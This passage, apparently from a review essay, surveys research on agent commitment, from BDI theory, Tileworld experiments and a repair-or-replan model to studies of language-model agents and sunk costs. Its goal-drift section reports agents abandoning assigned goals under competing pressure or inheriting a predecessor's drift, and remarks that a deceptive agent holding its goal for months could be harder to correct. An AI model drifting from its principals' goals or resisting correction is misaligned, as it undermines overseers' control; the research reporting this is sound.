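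"Single-minded" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, but an agent that follows the rule can still be very stubborn, because it can believe that a plan is probably mistaken without believing that it is impossible. A gardener that puts the probability of a flaw at 0.7, or even 0.99, still thinks the channel might work, so on the ordinary reading of the rule it keeps digging, however good the water tank is.

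Read strictly, the formal rule has nearly the opposite effect. An agent in this logic believes something only if it is true in every world the agent considers possible. If a gardener isn't sure of the slope, then in at least one of those worlds the channel runs uphill and digging can't make it work. The gardener therefore doesn't believe that the channel can work, and has to give up at the slightest doubt. Neither reading helps much when an agent has to weigh a probability of 0.7 against the value of a water tank, because the logic can't express probabilities.

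An agent can also have one strategy for its ends and another for its means. Rao and Georgeff mention an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, so it can change its goals but won't reconsider how it pursues them. Bostrom's agents would be roughly the reverse, since they protect their final goals but readily change their subgoals.

*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) replaced the yes-or-no belief with a number. Its simulated robot, Milou, has to fetch a potato crisp from each of two rooms in a food factory and take both to a laboratory. Milou's navigation system continually rates the adequacy of its current plan from 0 to 1. On the way to room A, Milou finds the main door closed, and the rating drops to 0. The system then finds another route, through a cluttered corridor, and rates it at 0.2.

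Milou can still reach room A, so on the ordinary reading a single-minded robot would take the corridor. But the low rating prompts Milou to reconsider, and it goes to room B first. When it comes back, the door is still closed and the rating falls again. Milou reconsiders, finds no alternative and takes the corridor. This was one simulated run to illustrate the design, but it shows how an agent can have good reason to drop a poor plan and later follow it, depending on its alternatives.

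### The value of thinking again

Milou's second round of thinking changed nothing, so in hindsight it was a waste of time. Parsons and colleagues describe an ideal agent as one that deliberates exactly when doing so will change its intentions. No agent can do this directly, because it would have to know the result of its thinking before it started.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had already proposed a rule that an agent can apply using estimates. They treated thinking as one more action with an expected utility. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, explain the rule step by step. At any moment the agent has a default action, which is what it will do if it stops thinking now. The value of a computation is

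(expected utility of the action chosen after thinking) − (expected utility of the default action) − (cost of the time).

The agent performs the computation with the highest value, repeats this until no computation has a positive value, and then acts. For example, a chief executive who is about to close some factories could first run a simulation that takes a week. The simulation is worth running if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the week's delay.

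For the gardener, finishing the channel is worth 20 and using the buckets is worth 15. It estimates a 20% chance that rechecking its slope calculation would reveal an error and prove the channel flawed. If that happened, it would gain 25 by switching to the buckets, because it would get 15 instead of losing 10 on a useless ditch. The expected improvement from checking is therefore 0.2 × 25 = 5. If each minute of checking reduces this by 1, a three-minute check has a net value of 2 and is worth doing. A six-minute check has a net value of −1, so the gardener should keep digging.

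This is similar to the earlier calculation about surveying the slope, except that a survey provides new evidence about the ground. Here the gardener already has all the measurements and is only deciding whether to spend more time on them.

Calculating the value of every possible line of thought would take far too long, so Russell and Wefald have the agent look one step ahead and treat each computation as if it were the last before acting. This can make the agent stop thinking too early. Suppose the three-minute check consists of one minute to find the old measurements and two minutes to redo the arithmetic. Finding the measurements never changes the gardener's choice by itself, so this step has a value of −1 and the gardener never begins. *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this mistake by including the benefit of continuing to think in the best possible way in a computation's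 value, but this value is much harder to calculate.

The agent also needs to estimate how much its thinking is likely to help, which it can do from records of similar computations. An agent that has rarely checked its plans has few such records, so it has little evidence that checking is worthwhile.

Researchers still use the rule. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to language model reasoning, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to agents that operate software through a graphical interface.

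### Tileworld

Tileworld is a simulated grid on which obstacles, tiles and holes appear and disappear. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced it in 1990 as a simple way to test how agents cope with change. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version in which an agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, one that replanned after four steps, and a bold agent that replanned only after carrying out its whole plan. They also varied how long planning took and how quickly the world changed.

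Boldness might help because an agent that replans less often spends less time planning. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, planning takes as long as four steps, and the agent stands still while it plans. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units of time. An agent that replans every four steps makes three plans and takes 22 units, and the cautious agent, which replans after every step, makes ten plans and takes 50. If planning takes only as long as one step, the times are 11, 13 and 20, so caution adds much less delay.

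The bold agent did best when planning was slow, but it lost its lead when planning was fast and the world changed rapidly, because it would keep walking towards a hole that had disappeared. Kinny and Georgeff then let it replan when its target disappeared, and with this one change it did best in every condition.

In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the original bold agent was nearly blindly committed, and the improved one was nearly single-minded. The result fits Bratman's idea that an agent should ignore most doubts and respond to specific signs of trouble. However, the best agent in this experiment kept its plan while the plan was still good and dropped it as soon as there was nothing left to reach, so it didn't persist with a plan it knew would fail.

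In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a more complicated Tileworld. Agents now had more to think about because they had to watch their fuel, build stockpiles and match tiles to holes by shape. She ran 51 trials for each combination of 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan.

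More committed agents tended to score higher, though beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The advantage of the most committed agent over the least committed one grew as the world sped up, then shrank. The most committed agent never scored lower in the range Pollack tested, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. In a slow world, an agent has few new options and plenty of time to consider them, so it loses little by thinking. As the world speeds up, it loses more by thinking, but also more by missing a good opportunity. In the fastest world, both agents scored very badly.

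Pollack's agents filtered out new options that conflicted with their existing goals, unless an option looked important enough to override the filter. Her experiment is therefore mainly about whether to give up a good plan for a better one. It is less relevant to an agent that has evidence its plan is flawed, such as a gardener that has just seen water running the wrong way.

### Letting the agent decide how committed to be

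A designer who knows how fast the world will change can choose a suitable level of commitment in advance, and otherwise could leave the choice to the agent. Schut and Wooldridge did the latter in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* by applying Russell and Wefald's rule to an agent in a simplified Tileworld.

Their adaptive agent compares the distance to its current target with an estimate of how close a new hole is likely to be. It calculates the estimate by dividing the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average distance is 10 and the agent expects two new holes, the estimate is 5. The agent keeps walking if its target is closer than the estimated distance and otherwise reconsiders.

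Schut and Wooldridge compared this agent with a bold agent that never replanned partway through a plan and a cautious one that replanned before every action. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps on a grid 20 squares wide. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored higher than the other two at every rate of change. The bold agent did better than the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but the cautious agent overtook it when the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80.

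When planning took longer, the adaptive agent's lead over the bold agent almost disappeared, and the cautious agent's performance fell the most. Schut and Wooldridge still consider the adaptive agent better than the bold one because it took far fewer actions to get a similar score. That is a good reason to prefer it if moving uses fuel, but the score didn't penalize movement.

The adaptive agent reconsidered more often when the world changed faster. It also reconsidered more often when planning took longer, which is surprising because each reconsideration then took more time. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen in the world while a slow planner works, so its plan is more likely to be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

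The main limitation of these experiments is that a plan could go wrong because the world changed after the agent made it, but never because the agent had reasoned badly. Kinny and Georgeff's agents knew the present state of the world perfectly and made only correct plans. Schut and Wooldridge told their agent how often holes appeared and disappeared, and it always chose the nearest hole and the fastest route.

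The gardener that misjudged the slope is in a different position. Nothing has changed since it made its plan, so an agent that watches only for change would see no reason to reconsider. When a Tileworld agent does replan, it gets a correct plan for its trouble, but the gardener might repeat its mistake. And a hole that has disappeared leaves no room for doubt, whereas the gardener has to decide what to do about a plan that is only probably wrong. (Misstated goals don't come up either, because the agents' only task is to score the points that the experimenters assigned.)

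More recent work has relaxed some assumptions but still assumes that the planner has an accurate model of its surroundings. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, describe an agent that learns when, where and how to plan in a world with random events. For example, a robot crossing a radioactive site can stop to plan where the radiation is low and then move through the dangerous areas without pausing. Budd and colleagues say that deciding how much to think when the model may be wrong is still largely an open problem.

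### Repairing, replanning or abandoning

The agents discussed so far could only keep a plan or reconsider it, but an agent can also repair the broken part and keep the rest. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule for choosing between repairing the plan, replanning from scratch and abandoning the goal. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses possible investments whose value the paper's themes could affect. Tewari proves the results mathematically and checks them by computer, but doesn't test them on working agents.

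In the model, an event such as an airline cancelling a flight breaks a share d of the plan, where d runs from 0 to 1. Repair takes more work as d increases, and the repaired plan is usually somewhat worse than the best plan the agent could have made from scratch. Replanning gives the agent the best plan still available, but the agent has to build a whole new plan. Replanning also tends to change many more actions, which can be a problem for people who have arranged their own work around the old plan.

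Suppose a plan has 10 actions and the best plan still available is worth V. A fresh plan costs 20. A repair costs 10d and lowers the quality of the result by 30d. Repairing changes 0.2d of the actions and replanning changes 0.6 of them. If each changed action costs other people s, the two options are worth:

repair: V − 30d − 10d − (0.2d × 10 × s) = V − 40d − 2ds

replan: V − 20 − (0.6 × 10 × s) = V − 20 − 6s

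If changing the plan harms nobody, s is 0 and the agent should repair when 40d is less than 20, or when d is below 0.50. If each changed action does 1 unit of harm to others, the agent should repair when 42d is less than 26, so the threshold rises to about 0.62.

An agent can therefore have good reason to keep the worse of two plans. At d = 0.6, repairing the existing plan costs 24 in money and quality, while a fresh plan costs only 20. But repair changes 1.2 actions on average, compared with 6 for replanning. Repair is the better choice once each change costs others more than about 0.83.

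The agent should abandon the goal when something else is worth more than either repairing the plan or replanning. Suppose V is 100 and s is 1, so that replanning is worth 74 and repairing a plan with damage d is worth 100 − 42d. If the agent could do something else worth 80, it should never replan. It should repair the plan if the damage is below about 0.48 and abandon the goal if the damage is greater.

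Tewari also considers what happens as planning takes fewer resources, which is relevant to agents that use language models to plan. When replanning takes no resources, the only reason in the model to keep a plan is that other people rely on it. The agent should then replan after any damage if changes harm nobody, but if each change does 1 unit of harm to others, it should still repair the plan when d is below 0.14.

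This reason doesn't apply to every change. The model treats a changed action as a burden on others even when they would welcome the change. If the cook wants the gardener to give up its flamethrower plan, penalizing the gardener for each change would make it more likely to persist.

### How far damage spreads

The value of d depends on how the steps of the plan fit together. If each of ten steps depends on the one before, breaking the first damages the whole plan, while breaking the last damages only that step. On average, one broken step damages 5.5 steps. If the steps form two separate chains of five, the average is 3, and if they are all independent, it is 1. A gardener that waters each plant separately can fix a mistake much more easily than one that depends on a single long channel.

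Suppose a plan has ten steps in a single chain and the fifth breaks. This damages six of the ten steps, so d is 0.6. The agent should replan if nobody else depends on the plan, and repair it if each changed action imposes a penalty of 1 on others. Six damaged steps is the worst case, because the agent may find a substitute for the fifth step that leaves the later ones intact.

If the agent doesn't know how bad the damage is, checking first may be worthwhile, as with the survey of the slope. Suppose changes harm nobody and d is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Repairing without checking takes 20 units on average, the same as replanning. If the agent checks first, it can repair the plan when d is 0.2, which takes 8 units, and replan when d is 0.8, which takes 20, for an average of 14. A check is therefore worth up to 6 units. If d were equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, the agent would replan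 in either case, so checking would be a waste. Always replanning can be the right policy for an agent whose plans usually fail badly, provided that a new plan is better than giving up.

### Living with a flawed plan

When small problems keep arising, Tewari's agent may go on using a plan that it would never choose if it were starting again. Suppose the gardener's finished channel leaks water worth 1 a day. If the strawberries need only three more days of water and any repair would mean a loss of 5, the gardener should leave the leak alone. It is right to continue with a plan it knows is flawed, because it would lose more by changing the plan than by keeping it.

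But the agent shouldn't keep patching forever. Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan a little more awkward to carry out, and calls the accumulated burden patch debt. If this burden can grow beyond the extra effort of replanning, the agent will eventually replace the plan; otherwise it might patch indefinitely. Some repairs simplify a plan, so the assumption may not always hold.

Tewari didn't fit the model to data, but some experiments support its assumption that replanning changes more of a plan than repair does. In one set of planning problems that Maria Fox and colleagues studied in 2006, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66%. Tewari also cites a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents in which no single strategy was best in every situation. (A later section looks at what language model agents actually do after an error.)

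The basic model assumes that replanning works. In an appendix, Tewari allows it to fail, which brings the model closer to the problem of unreliable reasoning. Suppose V is 100, changes harm nobody, and the agent gets 50 if it has to abandon the goal. If replanning succeeds only eight times in ten, it is worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 20 = 70,

instead of 80. If repairs always work, the agent should now repair the plan up to damage of 0.75, because replanning has become less attractive. If repairs also fail two times in ten, and the agent then tries to replan, the threshold is about 0.71.

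An agent that plans badly may therefore have a reason to keep more of an old plan, but this helps only if the undamaged part is sound. In the model, the damage consists of the steps that a disruption broke and the steps that depend on them. The gardener can treat almost the whole channel as damaged if it knows that it misjudged the slope, but not if it knows only that its planning often goes wrong, because then it has no broken step to start from.

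## Experiments on whether language models cling to failing courses of action

Rao and Georgeff could specify exactly when their agents would give up an intention. Language models have no such written rule, so researchers have to give a model a failing project and observe how readily it abandons it. Most have borrowed their tests from psychology, where escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. People often do this and write about it, so a model might have learned to do the same from its training text.

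### What people do

The best-known experiment is by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw (1976). Business students played an executive who gives research money to one of two divisions of a company. Some students chose the division themselves, while others inherited the choice. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done well or badly, and asked them to divide a second, larger sum between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly tended to put the most money back into it.

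Later attempts to replicate Staw's study have had mixed results. FORRT's replication page, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failure and one mixed outcome. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

The evidence that people respond to sunk costs in general is stronger. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that has invested $10 million in a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing yet and that an employee was suggesting it spend $1 million on the same plane. Only 10 agreed.

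In another group, students who had "spent" the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, while those who hadn't put it at 34. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether this optimism led people to continue or came after they had decided to.

They also ran a test with real money, in which the ticket seller at a university theatre gave some buyers of a $15 season ticket a random discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, buyers who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in both discount groups. Each group had fewer than 20 people, the result was only just statistically significant, and the difference had mostly disappeared by the second half of the season.

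Arkes and Blumer think people carry on because they don't want to look wasteful. If so, it should matter whose money it was, but their evidence on this was equivocal. When the story described somebody else's company, 64% still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 85% when the student was its president. In another of their stories, about two ski trips booked for the same weekend, it made no significant difference whether the student had paid for the trips or won one on the radio. Studying economics didn't help either. About a third of students chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, whether or not they had taken a course that covered sunk costs. (Whether honouring a sunk cost is always irrational is a separate dispute, which an earlier section covered.)

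### A language model as the investor

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, put OpenAI's o4-mini through 6,500 trials based on Staw's task. In the first 2,000, the model had $20 million to divide between two divisions, one of which had already received $10 million. On average it gave that division the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Who made the first investment | After good results | After bad results |
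|---|---|---|
| The model | 14.41 | 4.65 |
| A predecessor | 14.19 | 5.18 |

After bad results, the model cut the division's share to about a quarter. It gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one it had not, which is the opposite of the effect of responsibility that Staw reported. It did this even though the prompt said that its job depended on its judgment.

In the next 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. It never endorsed putting more money into a failing division. Barkett and colleagues take this as more evidence of sound cost-benefit reasoning, but the other results don't fit that explanation very well. The model endorsed moving money out of a failing division only 12.6% of the time, compared with 85.8% for a successful one, so it wasn't obviously weighing future earnings.

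The results changed when two copies of the model discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 trials when one was the vice president and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when they were peers who had to decide together.

This very large difference would worry anyone who hopes that a second agent will catch the first one's mistakes, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money going to the consumer division as 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 between peers, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Those shares would average about 0.73 over all the trials, but the paper reports an overall average of 0.487, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. It also isn't possible to say how much of the escalation came from having a partner, because the lone model's results are in dollars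 and the pairs' are in yes-or-no verdicts.

### An executive with something to lose

The last 2,000 trials produced the result that looks most like human escalation. The prompt cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years, and that division was now declining while another grew. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, and the executive was also getting divorced, paying for a child's college and at risk of losing the job. Asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the declining division 69% on average, and at least 60% in nearly every trial.

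It isn't clear that this is a bias. Suppose that moving $10 million to the growing division would add $3 million to the company's profits but reduce the value of the executive's options by $200,000. The company should want the move, but an executive who mostly cares about paying the college fees should not, for reasons that have nothing to do with money already spent. A plan that is failing the company may still serve the executive well enough. Staying employed and holding on to money are also classic convergent instrumental goals, so convergence might help explain the allocation, but only because the prompt gave the executive those worries.

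A control group could have separated these explanations, for example by giving the same executive options in the growing division or by having the executive join the company only last week. Barkett and colleagues had no such group and compared the allocations with an even split, which isn't necessarily what an unbiased investor would choose. The prompt also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs and thinking about a legacy, which comes close to describing the behavior under test. The study does show that a description of a character can lead a model to fund a declining division, even though the same model cut such a division's funding in the simpler task.

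### A test that found no effect

A model may behave like the subjects of a famous experiment because it recognises the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this by running each experiment in several versions. The prompts either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and they used either the textbook story or an invented one with the same structure. Bose also varied the model's persona, describing it in one sentence as agreeable or sceptical, or giving no description.

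Naming the experiment in the prompt could greatly change a model's behavior. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, actors all give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of people go along with them. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but it conformed 83% of the time when the prompt did, sometimes stating the correct answer before overriding it.

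Sunk costs had no such effect. Bose ran the sunk-cost test only on gpt-oss-120B, in twelve combinations of label, story and persona, with 160 responses in each. In nine of them, mentioning an earlier investment did not change how often the model continued, and in the other three it changed the rate by less than two percentage points. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points.

The models read in the stories that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, so a model could stop without working this out itself. Arkes and Blumer's students also knew that the rival's plane was better, and most of them continued anyway, so the contrast with people still holds. But Bose's test can't show what a model does when it hasn't been told that its project is failing.

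### Dead ends in a search

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) studied agents that had to discover for themselves that a course of action was failing. The researchers wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations, and questions such as which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. One chain of documents leads through the curator's biography to the right answer. Another starts from the organising committee, continues to a different person and company, and never connects to the question.

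Xiao and Yu filled some agents' histories with ten searches along the wrong chain before the agents began. Other agents started with no history or with ten irrelevant searches of the same form and nearly the same length. The irrelevant searches controlled for the possibility that a long history might make any agent less flexible, whatever it contained. Every agent then had 12 calls of its own to search or open documents, and Xiao and Yu recorded whether at least one search moved onto the productive chain.

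With no history, all nine models in this comparison always made the switch. With irrelevant history, eight still always did, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next did so 87% of the time. Compared with irrelevant history, the dead-end history reduced switching in every model except MiniMax M2.5. The rate fell by 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, to 23.5%, and by 17.4 points for GLM-5, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The eight models other than Qwen3-Next still left the wrong path at least four times in five.

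This result is much better controlled than the executive's, but it may not be a sunk-cost effect. Unlike the irrelevant searches, the dead end gives the agent names to follow up and a company that might look like an answer, so the agent might stay because the trail looks promising. Xiao and Yu also presented the earlier work as notes, attributed either to the agent itself or to a previous assistant, and found no detectable difference between the two for any model. If the agents were staying because they were reluctant to waste their own effort, they should have abandoned somebody else's work more easily.

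In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu had the agents do the unproductive work themselves by rigging the first five searches to return dead-end documents. Many agents stopped before making a sixth search. Of those that continued, about half of the Claude Haiku 4.5 agents switched, compared with roughly four in five or more for every other model. Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of the 25 cases where it continued, but it stopped early in the other 175. An agent that answers after five bad searches isn't exactly persisting, so these numbers are hard to compare with the main result.

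Xiao and Yu also tested whether agents look for evidence that could prove them wrong. A user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol by more than 40 points, mostly because they searched in ways that no longer turned up the opposing documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

Telling the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis recovered 30 points of accuracy for Luna and 40 for Sol. The same instruction made MiniMax M2.5 about 10 points less accurate, although the model opened more of the opposing documents than before. MiniMax seems to have misread what it found, and Good's theorem doesn't cover that case.

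### Half-full nets and failed potions

Xiao and Yu's agents had no real progress to lose by changing direction. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a game, adapted from research on people, in which switching can lose progress. The player fills nets with crabs, fish or octopuses, and each net can hold only one kind of animal. Each turn offers some number of each animal. Taking a different animal from last time empties the net, and the offers sometimes jump suddenly.

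Here it can be right to stay with a worse offer. Suppose a net holds 20 animals and already contains 12 crabs. If crabs come two at a time and fish five at a time, either choice fills the net in four more turns. If the fish offer jumps to ten, starting again takes only two turns, and the player should dump the crabs. Molinaro and colleagues used a model of the game to work out how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player scores 0, and a higher score means more persistence than the game justifies. They ran each language model 40 times:

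| Player | Excess persistence | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 was more persistent than people and filled about two fewer nets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched only once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, gave up too early and did by far the worst, though its behavior was erratic in general. Gemini's behavior was closest to people's, but the original data were public and may have been in its training data.

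In Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment, the player chooses which of six potions to brew and then guesses the recipe. People gradually worked through the potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 7% of turns. In at least half of its 50 runs, it never got a recipe right during the main part of the game. When acrobatic moves replaced the potions and the rest of the game stayed the same, its success rate rose to 45%. GPT-5.4, playing through a web browser as a person would, also tended to repeat the same choices whether or not they worked.

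Nobody had promised the models a reward for learning the recipes, so it would be an overstatement to say that they were pursuing a goal badly. Still, repeating a recipe that has just failed is useless in a game where the right recipe never changes. Very little was at stake in the earlier attempts, so a reluctance to waste them probably doesn't explain the repetition.

### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because some prompts revealed more than others. Bose's stories stated that the project was a bad bet, and Barkett and colleagues gave the lone investor financial results and told it to consider future earnings. The search agents had to detect for themselves that a trail was unproductive, and the net-fillers had to keep recalculating as the offers changed. A model can have learned that past spending is irrelevant and still fail to detect when that principle applies. But the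 prompts can't fully explain the difference, because o4-mini was also given the bad results when it played the executive and when it discussed the investment with a peer.

Recognising a famous experiment probably matters less for sunk costs than one might expect. If models were reproducing the textbook result, naming the experiment should have produced the effect in gpt-oss-120B, as it did for conformity. Writing about sunk costs may nearly always recommend ignoring them, so a model that recognises the problem would also have learned the recommended answer. This could have helped o4-mini, whose prompts kept Staw's story and even his dates of 1967 and 1972. It can't fully explain Bose's result, since the invented stories produced the same result as the textbook one.

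The models clearly differ. Xiao and Yu gave nine of them identical tasks and found effects ranging from zero to 63.5 points, and Molinaro and colleagues found everything from quitting too early to almost never switching. A result for o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is therefore weak evidence about another company's model or even about OpenAI's later ones. Averages over several biases are even less informative. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that triggers for judgment biases shifted the answers of three older models by about 3 to 8 points, but that figure combines sunk costs with anchoring, base-rate neglect and a preference for the status quo.

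A simpler explanation may cover several of the positive results. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and an agent's history is part of the text it continues. Ten searches along one trail make an eleventh more likely, no matter who made the first ten, and a character who has championed a division for twenty years is likely to keep championing it. This would explain why authorship made no detectable difference to the search agents. But this hypothesis doesn't by itself explain why MiniMax M2.5 was immune or why the lone investor abandoned its own choice so easily.

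### Holding on to the goal over a long run

An agent can also continue a course of action while losing the goal it was meant to serve. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for this in a simulated stock market. They gave each agent a goal, such as keeping emissions low, and then pressured it with a competing goal, such as making a profit. Every agent drifted from its assigned goal to some extent.

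In one part of the experiment, agents first pursued profit as an instrumental goal, to test whether they would then act on their final goal. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted from the final goal. This is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom predicts, since these agents kept pursuing the subgoal at the expense of the final goal. The models again differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted little and never stated the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini stated a wrong one in most of its runs.

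Agents drifted significantly less when instructed to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore any others. This is useful if the assigned goal is the right one, but the same instruction would require a gardener with a misstated goal to disregard the cook.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with more recent models, which were told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. These models mostly kept to the goal under direct pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. As with the search agents, a history of someone else's mistakes was enough to make a model persist in them. This could easily happen in practice if a developer replaces the model behind a long-running task and gives the new one its predecessor's records.

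The paper also points out a drawback of agents that don't drift. Agents currently can't pursue one goal steadily over a long period, which limits how much damage a deceptive one could do. An agent that kept its goal through months of work and pressure would not have this limit, and might also be harder for people to correct.

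## What language model agents do after an error in long tasks

In most of the sunk-cost experiments, researchers gave the model a project that was already failing. In longer tasks, agents make their own mistakes and have to notice them unprompted. If an agent has reasoned its way to carrying on, its record should show that it noticed the problem and judged the alternatives worse.

### Wrong turns with a better option available

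*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 questions about a simulated retail business. To answer a question, an agent searches a library of 1,665 tools, each of which takes some pieces of information and returns others. For example, it might have to find an order number before it can look up a refund. Every question takes at least five different tool calls, and the prompt states that every question is solvable.

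Liu and colleagues know every valid route to each answer, so they can tell whether a call made progress, meaning it produced something new that at least one route needs. They call a failed run "irrecoverable drift" if the agent makes some progress, then makes a useless call, and never makes progress again. Drift accounted for 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Across the four models in this analysis, agents that got back on track but still failed accounted for only 3.0% of failures. This figure excludes runs that recovered and succeeded, so it doesn't show that agents rarely recover.

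In failed runs, 78.0% of useless calls came after the agent had already found a tool that would have moved it forward, so a lack of better alternatives doesn't explain why these agents continued. They tended to choose something they had found recently, while the useful tool was often further back in their history. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool reappeared in recent search results after the agent had drifted, and agents often still didn't choose it.

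Not all of the agents that failed were clinging to a plan. GPT-5.4 ended 77.3% of its failures by saying it couldn't find the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash ended 90.8% of its failures after repeated unproductive searches, and Llama 3.3 70B usually gave a wrong value as its answer. More persistence helped little in a harder version of the test, where Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring whenever they stopped with a wrong answer, up to five times per question. Most models gained less than five percentage points.

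In the harder version, broken tools replaced some of the working ones, but at least one valid route always remained. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to 11.36% when that route was the longest one. Agents did worst when a tool failed silently, for instance by returning "tuna" as the status of a refund. GPT-5.4 used the bad value in a later call 55.9% of the time. When a tool returned an explicit error message, none of the four models treated the message as data. An agent that passes "tuna" along has excellent evidence that something is wrong but shows little sign of noticing, so it isn't weighing a doubtful plan against the alternatives.

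### Replanning on live websites

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) studied what happens when an agent does stop to reconsider. Their main agent used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 104 tasks such as finding the GameStop nearest to a zip code and setting it as the home store. The agent first wrote a plan made of subgoals. If it couldn't complete a subgoal after several attempts, it decided whether the plan could still work, then either continued from the last completed subgoal or wrote a new plan. It could reconsider only once per task.

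The revised plans were less similar to the ones people had written. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in a formal planning language. Yet the agent completed a larger share of its subgoals after replanning. Aghzal and colleagues think this is because it had explored the website by then.

An agent could also complete more subgoals by setting itself easier ones, so it matters that its success on whole tasks improved too. GPT-5-nano also judged whether the tasks had succeeded, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. How closely an agent's plan resembles a human plan is a poor measure of whether the agent was right to change its plan. Even with the human plans, the agent succeeded only 36.4% of the time, mostly because it had trouble turning subgoals into the right clicks.

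The same agent could also get stuck. In 10.4% of failures it had repeated one action more than three times, and 34.2% of all its actions changed nothing on the page. Such repetition seems unlikely to be a considered decision.

### How recording a failure can cause a repeat

A language model agent usually works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, and the surrounding software runs it and adds both the call and its result to the text the model reads before its next step. If the call fails, this text contains the failed call word for word, followed by an error message. Developers expect the message to discourage the model from making the same call again.

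Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this on six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each test item stops an agent just before a mistake, such as a call to a calendar with a badly formatted date. Gumaan calculates how likely the model is to write that exact call, first without the failure in its history and then with it:

change = log P(failed call, with the failure recorded) − log P(failed call, without it)

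The change was positive on average for all six models, with a mean of 17.38. It would have been negative if the error message had worked as intended. The mean is equivalent to about 1.03 per token (a word or part of a word), or a factor of 2.8.

Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. When the models always wrote the most likely next token, they produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. Two of the six models never produced it.

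Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no sign of whether the call had worked. This splits the change into the effect of having the call in the text and the effect of marking it as a failure. For the largest model, the result was

11.67 + 2.24 = 13.91.

Most of the increase came from the presence of the call, and the call's wording accounted for 83% of the effect overall. The error message added a little more, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and the faulty detail again. In a separate test on repairing short programs, error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but the tendency to copy was far stronger.

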